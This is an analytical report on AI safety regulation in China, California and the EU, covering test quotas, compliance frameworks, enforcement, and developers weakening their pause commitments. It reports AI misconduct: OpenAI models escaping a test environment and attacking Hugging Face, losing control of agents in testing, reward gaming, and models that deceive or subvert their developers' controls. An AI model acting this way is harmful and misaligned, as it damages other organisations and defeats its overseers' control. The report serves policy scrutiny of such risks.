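| Test material | Minimum size | Minimum for each risk or subject | Updated at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords for spotting unsafe content | 10,000 | 200 for each of 8 political and public-order risks; 100 for each of 9 kinds of discrimination | Weekly |
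| Questions that might draw unsafe answers | 2,000 | 50 for each of those 17 risks; 20 for each of 14 others | Monthly |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 20 for each of the same 17 risks | Monthly |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 20 for each listed subject, such as Chinese history or gender | Monthly |

The 14 other risks include copyright infringement, defamation, breaches of privacy, and wrong answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Quotas for individual risks account for 1,130 of the 2,000 questions, and 850 of those are about politics, public order and discrimination. The questions a model should answer cover China's political system, culture and history, so a developer can't pass by making its model refuse to discuss China.

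A model passes if at least 90 percent of its sampled answers contain none of the 31 risks. The developer has to organise another assessment after any important update.

The Chinese test covers the content of a model's answers, whereas Western frameworks also cover its abilities. A model that could explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen but refuses when asked would pass the Chinese test. Testers following Anthropic's or OpenAI's framework would try to get the information anyway, because a user who got past the refusal could use it. A developer can also pass the Chinese test with 100 bad answers in 1,000, which may be acceptable for insults but is too many for working instructions for a weapon.

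Since 1 September 2025, developers have also had to label what their models produce, both with labels people can see and with hidden ones in the file's metadata. According to the compliance firm Tech Jacks Solutions, the labelling standard is the only mandatory one of four generative AI standards that took effect that year.

After release, the developer monitors user inputs for attacks, employs staff to check the quality of answers, and handles complaints. If it finds that its model has produced illegal content, the CAC's measures require it to stop the output, retrain the model and tell the authorities. Separate CAC rules, in force since November 2025, give most companies four hours to report a serious network security incident. California allows 15 days for most AI incidents and 24 hours when someone's life is in immediate danger.

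The Chinese deadline is much shorter, but the CAC wrote it for hacked and broken networks. A model deceiving its testers inside the company may not count as an incident. In September 2025, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued a voluntary guide to AI emergencies with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety consultancy Concordia AI, notes that the guide does not explicitly address frontier risks.

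### The rules and drafts of 2026

Regulators added more rules in 2026, mostly for particular products. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes new limits on companion chatbots and a TC260 report that proposes eight standards for AI agents, six of them for the next year or two. In January, TC260 also circulated a draft guide on the safe use of AI applications, *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), whose drafters included Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and two large state banks.

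The severe risks appear in a non-binding document, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260 issued this third version on 14 September under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The preface warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement and that its progress might outrun human control. The framework makes preventing loss of control one of its principles, but it calls promoting innovation the first priority and sets no mandatory thresholds for the most capable models.

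Voluntary guidance can still matter to a Chinese company. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), said regulators can measure a company against the framework even though it is not law. This year's guidance may also help a developer guess at the next standard. The test quotas of 2025, for example, grew out of a technical document that TC260 published in February 2024.

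Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* described this in 2025 as a deliberate method. After issuing its rules on generative AI, the CAC worked through TC260's yearly updates rather than hurrying to issue more binding law. By October 2026, legal experts had drafted AI laws, but China still had no general AI statute.

### What Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek disclose

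The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba an F for assessing severe risks and higher grades for current harms, the area that Chinese law covers best. They attributed all three companies' ratings more to Chinese regulation than to leadership by the companies.

Z.ai is the most open of the three. It has some means of responding to incidents and takes some precautions with models it uses internally. Its 2025 technical report on GLM-4.5 gives results on a multiple-choice test on subjects such as ethics, privacy and bias. These subjects are similar to those in the national standard and have little in common with the thresholds in a Western safety framework.

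Alibaba splits safety work between the team that builds its Qwen models and the company's security team. The reviewers found that Alibaba discloses more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. It also releases Qwen3Guard, a free set of filter models that flag unsafe requests and answers.

DeepSeek reportedly tested whether its models could copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, according to Zhang and colleagues, but did not publish the results. It did publish results on ordinary safety in a September 2025 *Nature* paper on its R1 model. DeepSeek rated the model's safety as moderate, similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and as better when the company's filters were running. People who download the weights get the model without those filters.

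The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 releases by nine Chinese developers between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Reporting on the count for the Russian site SecurityLab in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, Antipov (2026) writes that only nine releases, about 1 percent, came with published safety results at launch. Only three of those nine documents covered hacking or biological risks. Developers had published results for 31 releases in all, and 93 percent of the reasoning models had none.

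These figures overstate the neglect somewhat. They cover only published results, so they leave out any private testing. The nine developers also averaged 95 releases each, many of which must have been small variants of one model, and the count goes back to years when few developers anywhere published such results. The size of the gap is unclear without a count of American releases by the same method. Still, most of these releases came after the CAC's rules had made a security assessment compulsory. Developers that have done the assessment could publish the results with little extra work, but they usually don't, and the rules don't require them to.

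By autumn 2026 there were signs of change, mainly in conduct and organisation. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in October that ByteDance had a new safety department, that DeepSeek was working to stop its agents from gaming their rewards, and that Moonshot AI had curbed the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks. These changes did not include a published safety framework.

### Pledges and shared methods

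Some of the influences that made Western developers' safety practices similar also reach China. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments, although AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* noted in 2025 that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled them.

In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Baidu and ByteDance, also signed safety commitments under the state-backed AI Industry Alliance. They promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, with red-teaming and "alignment checks". Anthropic's employees would recognise all of these practices. But the Chinese companies did not promise to set capability thresholds or publish a framework, so outsiders have little to check.

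A revised version followed in July 2025 at a meeting of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as China's self-declared counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Signatories now promised to examine more closely the misuse of AI "in frontier fields". Five new companies joined, but DeepSeek did not sign this time.

The closest Chinese equivalent to a Western safety framework is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published in the same month for other developers to adopt. It sets two kinds of threshold, yellow lines and red lines. Developers add safeguards and oversight before continuing when a model approaches a yellow line. If a model crosses a red line, for example by making harmful biological agents easier to obtain and spread, the developer may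 have to restrict further work or withhold the release.

The methods are similar too. For biological risks, the framework recommends WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, two question sets that American researchers built. Shanghai AI Laboratory then tested Chinese and American models for hacking, deception, self-replication and other dangers that British and American testers also study. No model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuading people. Concordia AI now runs a monitoring platform and reported in August 2026 that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold.

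The state has its own tester, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). It assessed 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai for risks in the code they write, and rated one controllable, three low risk, nine medium and two high. It also measured how often people without expertise could get complete attack code from a model, which is very close to what OpenAI's and Amazon's thresholds cover. The February 2026 version of its benchmark gave frontier risks more weight, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

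Chinese testers therefore know these methods well. Their tests put little pressure on developers because CAICT keeps most of its results anonymous, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* points out. A company with a high-risk model loses no customers if nobody can tell which company it is. Readers of METR's report on four American developers also couldn't tell which company was which.

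Researchers also carry ideas between China and other countries. Zhang and colleagues, who work at Chinese, British and American universities, recommend that China require developers to maintain safety frameworks. One of them, Geng Hong of Fudan University, shares a name with one of the main drafters of the 2025 standard, which Fudan helped to write. If they are the same person, one of the standard's main drafters favours compulsory frameworks.

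### What keeps the practices apart

Chinese developers release many of their best models as open weights. Once people download copies, the developer can't impose filters on them, ban users' accounts or repair the copies later. Chinese law is poorly suited to open weights because most of its binding duties apply to services for people in mainland China. A developer can follow the rules for its own chatbot while anyone abroad downloads the same model without the filters.

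The Chinese state has encouraged open release. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* judged that state support had played a substantial role in the success of Chinese open models, but that there was no guarantee it would last. The government also wants AI adopted quickly. Antipov cites a government plan for new smart devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Delaying a product for a test that no regulator requires works against that target.

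Chinese developers also share few staff or outside testers with American ones, and their customers ask for different things. Customers in China care about Chinese rules, and foreign users who download the weights may never sign a contract with the developer.

Official priorities may matter most. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after the World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that Chinese developers generally treat safety as compliance, and that regulators still concentrate on content. If a developer treats safety as compliance with content rules, it will hire content specialists. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon.

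Several people the Asia Society met blamed American export controls, which leave Chinese developers with fewer chips for testing. This could explain thin evaluations, since drawing out a model's full ability takes a lot of computing. But developers don't need chips to write down who may stop a release and on what grounds, so the shortage can't explain the missing frameworks.

### Chinese responses to the restricted releases

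When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026, Chinese developers were some months behind. In June Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, predicted that China would have a comparable model before the end of the year. On 7 July Reuters reported that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, and *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) cited analysts who thought the rules might change soon. On 17 July President Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference that AI must always remain under human control.

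ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, written the day after Xi's speech, noted that Moonshot AI had released the next powerful model, Kimi K3, openly and without apparent scrutiny, and that the government did not seem to check new models for hacking or biological abilities. Its four writers disagreed about what would come next, but two thought China would most likely copy Anthropic's Project Glasswing, with ministries and trusted companies getting a dangerous model first.

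The first restriction came from a company, Z.ai, which announced on 14 August that it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). Vetted security partners took part in the testing. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights.

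Z.ai screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training carries over to a downloaded copy, and users can undo it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the permanent vetting at OpenAI and Anthropic. Two weeks is also very little time for defenders, since repairing one serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes about that long on average.

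Mistral did almost the same thing with Large 4 two months later. Z.ai and Mistral have different home laws, and neither law required this. Both companies probably paused because their models can hack, and then published because their businesses are built on open weights.

The danger was probably not the only reason for Z.ai's delay. Z.ai announced it five weeks after the Reuters report, when a cautious launch was a sensible way to head off a ban. ChinaTalk adds that Chinese developers talk to regulators regularly and informally, so officials may have asked for the pause privately. Z.ai could also have copied Anthropic. But Moonshot AI faced the same pressures in July and released Kimi K3 with no comparable delay, which suggests that Z.ai's own judgment made some difference.

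Despite the warnings, the government did not stop the release of open models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, pointed out in August that observers had been predicting a crackdown since January 2025 while releases continued. China introduced new export controls on AI in October, but Concordia AI concluded that they would not end open-weight releases.

### Passivity or compliance

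In its report, the Future of Life Institute tells all three Chinese companies that leaving severe risks entirely to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity". One of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, runs an AI safety institute in Beijing, so the criticism is not solely American, though the Future of Life Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades secret. The criticism is strongest against Z.ai because it did not keep the promise it made at Seoul.

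Eco-Business' opinion article *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* argues instead that China already has an extensive system for regulating the risks of AI. The record supports this on labelling and registration. Chinese developers had to label AI-made content before the comparable European duties took effect, and they had been registering models for more than two years when SB 53 came into force. Anthropic and OpenAI were writing about hypothetical catastrophes in those years, but no law required them to label fake photographs, and the Chinese rule would have been more useful to anyone deceived by one.

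The two sides are talking about different risks, and the critics have the better case on severe ones. China's compulsory tests would not show whether a model can help a beginner make a pathogen, and the companies have published very little of their own evidence on such risks. It is unclear how strictly officials enforce even the content rules. The translators of the 2025 standard at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, doubted that its stricter parts could be enforced in such a competitive industry.

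Chinese law has greatly affected the practices it covers. Developers that had no shared custom of testing for 31 kinds of content now have a common list, pass mark and filing procedure. The law has had little effect on other practices. Three years of compulsory assessments did not lead Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek to write thresholds for weapons or loss of control, even though a Chinese template has been available since July 2025. Z.ai also delayed GLM-5.3 without a legal duty to do so.

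A legal duty to have safety frameworks, which Zhang and colleagues recommend, is therefore the most likely way to get them from Chinese developers. These companies already employ people to meet the CAC's requirements, and several helped write the last standard, so they would probably produce the documents quickly. It is harder to predict whether they would then test their models differently, because the same staff could treat a framework as one more filing.

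## California and the EU: what changed when frameworks became a legal duty

California and the European Union already impose the kind of duty that Zhang and colleagues recommend for China. Most of the companies covered had published a safety framework beforehand, so comparing what they wrote and did before and after the legal deadlines is the most direct way to see what a law adds.

### What legislators copied and what they dropped

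Leading developers had already taken on the four duties that CSIS found in every document it compared, which range from writing a safety framework to reducing risks. CSIS also cites a 2025 Oxford University study that found a great deal of agreement between developers' published frameworks and the EU's code. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, said it formalised practices that responsible developers "already voluntarily follow".

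Legislators had also proposed stricter duties, and most of those failed.

| Proposed duty | Where | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Build in a full shutdown | California, SB 1047 | Governor vetoed the bill; later state bills left it out |
| Computing suppliers check who their customers are | California, SB 1047 | Governor vetoed the bill |
| Hold back a model whose risks are too high | New York, early RAISE Act | Legislators removed it |
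| Attorney general can propose covering smaller developers | California, early SB 53 | Legislators removed it |
| Protect whistleblowers | California, SB 53; New York, early RAISE Act | California kept it, New York removed it |
| Hire an outside auditor or evaluator | California, SB 53; New York, early RAISE Act; Illinois, SB 315 | Only Illinois kept it |

The outside audit came closest to becoming a general requirement. California legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. New York's bill included one from the start, but industry fought it fiercely and legislators took it out. Under both laws, developers now only have to disclose whether they used outside assessors. The California State Assembly's own analysts described the September 2025 version of SB 53 as "very light-touch" and much narrower than the vetoed bill. CSIS suggests that this version then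 became a benchmark, because the New York and Massachusetts bills quickly moved towards it.

Illinois kept its yearly audit, which starts in 2028. According to METR, the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor must list any material departures from the framework and recommend corrections. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. No developer has had to undergo this audit yet, so its effect is unknown.

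The EU's code instead asks for an outside evaluation of the model itself. But signatories can skip the evaluation if the model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if they can't find qualified evaluators.

Companies already performed most of the duties that survived, and most of those that failed would have required them to change. The duties that companies had not taken on voluntarily therefore provide the best evidence of what the laws changed.

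### Internal use, incidents and whistleblowers

Developers often use a new model internally before releasing it. SB 53 requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of that internal use and send a summary to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The Seoul commitments did not require such reports to officials, nor did they include the whistleblower protections that SB 53 provides.

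Incident reporting is also a new legal duty. The EU's code gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. California's law covers fewer events. Developers must report a catastrophe, a death or injury caused by loss of control or stolen weights, or a model that deceptively subverts its developer's controls.

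California also protects employees who assess or manage risk if they report a serious danger to the attorney general or federal authorities. Their employer must give them an anonymous way to raise such concerns internally. A new clause in Illinois bars retaliation for good-faith disclosures but doesn't specify who may receive them, so METR thinks it may protect employees who go to the press.

These duties probably add more than the duty to publish a framework, because they give officials information that companies had little reason to hand over. They are also the hardest to assess, because neither the quarterly summaries nor the whistleblowers' reports are public. Outsiders can't tell whether a company has improved its internal controls or only assigned someone to write the summary.

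### Five developers around the deadlines

| Developer | First framework | Published or revised near the deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Frontier Compliance Framework, 19 December 2025 |
| OpenAI | Late 2023 | Frontier Governance Framework, 28 May 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | 2024 | Third version, September 2025 |
| Meta | February 2025 | Revised by July 2026, then again in October under a new name |
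| xAI | Draft in February 2025 | New versions of 30 December 2025 and 30 June 2026 |

The California and EU laws clearly influenced when companies published their frameworks. Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with California's SB 53, thirteen days before the law took effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). xAI followed two days before the law took effect. OpenAI published its framework nine weeks before the EU could impose fines.

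It is less clear whether California's law bound all five. CSIS cites public estimates from May 2026 that put only three models above California's threshold of 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and about fifteen more above the EU's lower threshold. Developers rarely publish these figures, so Anthropic may have crossed California's threshold without outsiders knowing. It may also have decided that complying was easier than arguing about how much compute it had used.

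European law influenced which risks the companies listed, and harmful manipulation is the clearest example. Google DeepMind added a threshold for it in September 2025, weeks after agreeing to sign the code. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its voluntary framework that April, but its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists manipulation as one of four risks. xAI added it in June 2026. All three companies are Californian, but only their European market requires them to cover this risk, so European law is the most likely cause.

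OpenAI did much less about manipulation than the heading implies. It calls its approach "exploratory", sets no danger levels, and argues that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand. That may be true of influence campaigns, which depend on what users do with a model over weeks. But under this approach, OpenAI could satisfy this part of the code without committing to any new tests before release. Anthropic signed the same code, and its December announcement did not list manipulation.

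Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The Act still binds Meta, but Meta makes its case for compliance to officials rather than to the public. Meta kept revising its framework on much the same schedule as the signatories. Signing therefore made little visible difference, though SB 53 gave Meta a separate reason to revise.

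### One policy for the public and another for regulators

SB 53 fines a large developer for breaking its own framework, so every specific promise in that framework is a possible liability. Anthropic and OpenAI responded by keeping their voluntary policies and writing a second document to comply with the law.

Anthropic and OpenAI gave nearly identical reasons. Anthropic wrote that its Responsible Scaling Policy would continue to reflect what it believes best practice should be, even where that differs from legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) called its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal obligations. It added that the voluntary framework defines catastrophe differently and does not depend on computing thresholds set by law.

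The OpenAI texts can be compared clause by clause.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest level of hacking ability | "Critical": without human help, finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems, or carries out a new kind of attack from a general goal | "Tier 3", in nearly the same words |
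| What OpenAI does at that level | Halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards | Does not deploy the model while the remaining risk is above an acceptable level |
| What OpenAI does one level down | Tightens security, guards against misuse, and protects against deceptive behaviour when it uses the model heavily inside the company | Applies "appropriate" safeguards, with none tied to the level |
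| Internal use | Safeguards against misalignment in large-scale use | Covered "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight |
| Manipulation | Not a tracked risk since April 2025 | Covered, without levels |

OpenAI carried over its descriptions of danger into the legal document, but not the specific consequences. No clause requires OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches Tier 3, even if a regulator proves that it has. The document says OpenAI may approve further development where the remaining risk is acceptable, which implies that it might otherwise refuse, but this is much weaker than a promise to halt.

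The legal document is more precise about who is responsible. It makes the American company OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's law and gives the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversight for European purposes. OpenAI also promises to review the document every year and to publish reasons for material changes within 30 days. These clauses appear to have been drafted by lawyers with an inspection in mind, and they may help a regulator who needs to know whom to question.

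Gallagher makes the same complaint about Anthropic, calling its compliance framework significantly thinner than its voluntary policy because it defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The voluntary policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets out regular risk reports, outside review of those reports and a public list of safety goals. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it also commits Anthropic to keep filters, access controls and security measures on any model that crosses its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. In April 2026, Anthropic strengthened the outside review by letting the trust that elects most of its directors request a review and approve the reviewers.

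The legal document covers cyberattacks, as SB 53 requires, but the voluntary policy had stopped covering them by the time Anthropic withheld Mythos. The danger that prompted that decision therefore fell only under the legal document, which is otherwise the thinner of the two.

Gallagher concludes that Anthropic responded to the law by minimising its commitments, and that the company would probably pass an audit because it designed the framework to be easy to follow. A more charitable reading is also plausible, in which keeping the framework separate from the voluntary policy lets Anthropic continue experimenting in the latter. A cautious company would stop making ambitious public promises if breaking any of them could lead to a fine. The researcher Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, makes a similar argument for SB 53's lack of detail, saying that the technology changes too fast for legislators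 to set good standards.

The charitable reading has a weakness, however. Anthropic had praised SB 53 because it would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments under competitive pressure. Less than ten weeks later, Anthropic openly dropped its promise to pause from its voluntary policy, which SB 53's duty to follow a framework did not cover.

Labs' commitments in the EU may be firmer than their public documents show. OpenAI describes its governance framework as only the public summary of what the EU's code requires, and the full version goes to the AI Office.

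### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in the first week of February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. According to the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached a "High" level of hacking ability, but treated it as the first model to do so as a precaution.

Under the Preparedness Framework, that classification called for protections against the model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the model without these protections.

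OpenAI replied that the accusation was based on a misreading of the framework. It said the extra protections applied only when high hacking ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. According to its tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group, GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. But OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had only indirect tests for long-range autonomy, not a definitive one.

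The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing long tasks without human help. It also argued that a company that finds its own rule unclear should clarify it before releasing a model, not in the report accompanying the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, denied that the wording was ambiguous.

The watchdog's point about timing is the strongest, because it holds even if OpenAI's reading is right. SB 53 lets developers revise their frameworks, so OpenAI could easily have avoided any accusation of a breach by rewriting one sentence. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the episode "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

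California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no official finding has become public. The first test of the law therefore didn't settle whether ambiguity in a framework is resolved in the developer's favor. If it is, the easiest way for developers to comply is to word their frameworks vaguely.

The dispute resumed in July, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Those models had reportedly worked on their own for days, so the argument from lack of autonomy no longer applied. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, reported that several specialists thought the models might even have reached the "Critical" level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Johnston leaned towards that view but pointed out that the definition requires exploits "of all severity levels", which the attack may not have demonstrated.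 OpenAI did not say whether the models had reached that level, but promised a technical report.

Nolan's February article described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding in California, but her July article described the Preparedness Framework as voluntary. Between the two articles, OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework and named it as its framework under SB 53. The new framework has no direct counterpart to the protections at the centre of the February dispute, so the same release today would be much harder to challenge as a breach of the framework. California could still act if OpenAI made a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk in any document.

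### An attack outside the reporting rules

The Hugging Face attack also showed a gap in SB 53's duty to report incidents. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, but *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports, citing Politico, that no California rule required it to. Most of the law's categories of reportable incident require a death or an injury. The category for models that deceive their developers requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe and excludes behaviour that a test was designed to provoke.

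A month later OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. OpenAI was the first major developer to request changes to the law. Its request covered only conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI may have changed its mind about the danger, but it also had a commercial reason, since a wider law would put the same duty on competitors. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's.

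California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September without waiting for an amendment. He served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, as the California Department of Justice announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued on 16 November.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company missed signs of the escape for weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days. According to the complaint,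 OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but admitted more than 80 to investigators.

If those numbers are right, the public knew of at most a third of the incidents, and the rest came out because an official could demand answers. That is good evidence that legal powers bring out information that voluntary disclosure does not. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson said that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major developer has found, and he pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI has published since. No court has ruled on the allegations.

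### Enforcement so far

| Date in 2026 | Authority | Action | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | California attorney general | Would not confirm or deny an investigation of GPT-5.3-Codex | SB 53 |
| 24 August | EU AI Office | First formal requests for information | AI Act |
| 30 September | California attorney general | Subpoena to OpenAI | Investigation of the Hugging Face attack |
| 16 November | California attorney general | Lawsuit against OpenAI | Unfair competition and public nuisance |
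| By late November | European Commission | Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents | AI Act |

None of these actions is a fine under SB 53 or the AI Act. In the largest case so far, against OpenAI, California named two general laws on the front of its complaint, both far older than SB 53. The unfair competition law lets the state treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice, so SB 53 could still play a part. But California could have brought a similar case without a law on safety frameworks.

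Other officials are using general powers. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, was stepping up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

Private suits can do little to fill the gap. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's fines, so a member of the public can't sue a developer for breaking its framework. Employees can sue over retaliation, and Devin Kim's suit against xAI concerns retaliation. But Kim left the company in September 2025, three months before the law took effect, so his dismissal itself can't have violated it.

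### What a violation costs

The maximum fine under SB 53 is small for the companies it covers. Anthropic's annual revenue was approaching $20 billion when Gallagher wrote in spring 2026. The table shows how long companies of different sizes would take to earn the maximum fines.

| Yearly revenue | California: $1 million per violation | EU: €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million, the least that brings a developer under most of SB 53 | About 17 hours | About 12 days |
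| $20 billion | 26 minutes | 11 days |
| $100 billion | 5 minutes | 11 days |

A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day. If delaying a model by one day cost it just 2 percent of that day's sales, it would lose more than California's largest fine for a single violation. On these figures alone, the company would save money by breaking its framework, even if it were certain to be caught. The maximum European fine rises with a company's revenue, so it would still matter to a developer five times as large. But the AI Office has yet to show how close to that maximum a first fine would come.

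The penalty in California's lawsuit looks smaller still, at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents against both defendants, the total would be $400,000. But courts can count violations of the unfair competition law differently, for example by counting each misleading message to the public. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, under this law and a related one, for misleading marketing of pelvic implants. The state is also asking for any profits OpenAI made from the alleged violations and for court orders to change how the company operates. Those orders could affect its testing more directly than any fine in SB 53.

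## Promises to pause: withdrawn one by one, then sought jointly

California's SB 53 lets each developer write its own safety framework, so it does not require anyone to stop work on a dangerous model. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all voluntarily promised, in one form or another, to hold back a model if its safeguards were not ready. According to Future of Life Institute reviewers cited by Axios, all four had weakened or dropped these commitments by July 2026. The reviewers accused them of "moving the goalposts". Safety practices can therefore also converge by becoming weaker.

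### Old and new wording

| Developer | Promise to hold back | Text that later qualified or replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Until February 2026: "not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable | February 2026: of the safeguards it recommends to the whole industry, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| OpenAI | A model at the "High" danger level needs sufficient safeguards before release; one at "Critical" needs them during development too | April 2025: if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" |
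| Google DeepMind | May 2024: if safeguards are not ready, "we would put on hold" deployment or development, or add other protocols | April 2026: if similar public models have few safeguards, the risk added by a release "is likely low" |
| Meta | February 2025: if nothing can reduce a critical risk, "we will stop development" | April 2026: "Develop with Mitigations" |

Anthropic made the largest change. Version 3.0 of its policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of competitors, such as keeping its current filters, from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Protecting model weights at about RAND's SL4 level, which is meant to stop routine attacks by state agencies, is now only a recommendation for the industry. In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay a model that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams in either of two situations. The first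 is that Anthropic is clearly ahead of every competitor, and the second is that all competitors with comparable models have strong safety measures that Anthropic can't yet match. The first promise ends once Anthropic loses its lead.

OpenAI kept its rule but added an exception. The April 2025 revision of its *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has built or released a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presented the exception as a response to shifts in the industry, and Fortune (2025) reported that it drew criticism.

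Those conditions are real limits, but the last one still allows a large drop in safeguards. If a competitor's safeguards rate 3 out of 10 and OpenAI's rate 8, OpenAI could go down to 4 and still be more protective. If every developer had such a clause, the least careful developer's safeguards would set the minimum for the rest.

Google DeepMind's promise was weaker from the start, because its first framework let it add other protocols instead of pausing. In the next version, Google DeepMind (2025) made a pause one of several possible responses. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company considers what other public models can do, and how well their developers protect them, when it decides whether a remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. It can also keep developing a model that has crossed a misuse threshold, even if the safeguards for release aren't ready, provided the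 weights are secure enough, which can mean as secure as those of similar models elsewhere.

This method has a flaw when several companies use it. If five developers each compare their own model with a world that already contains the other four models, each can truthfully find that its model adds little risk, even when the total risk is high. But the same document also raised the standard for security against insiders and well-funded criminals. Partly for this reason, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a researcher at GovAI, calls the update an improvement overall.

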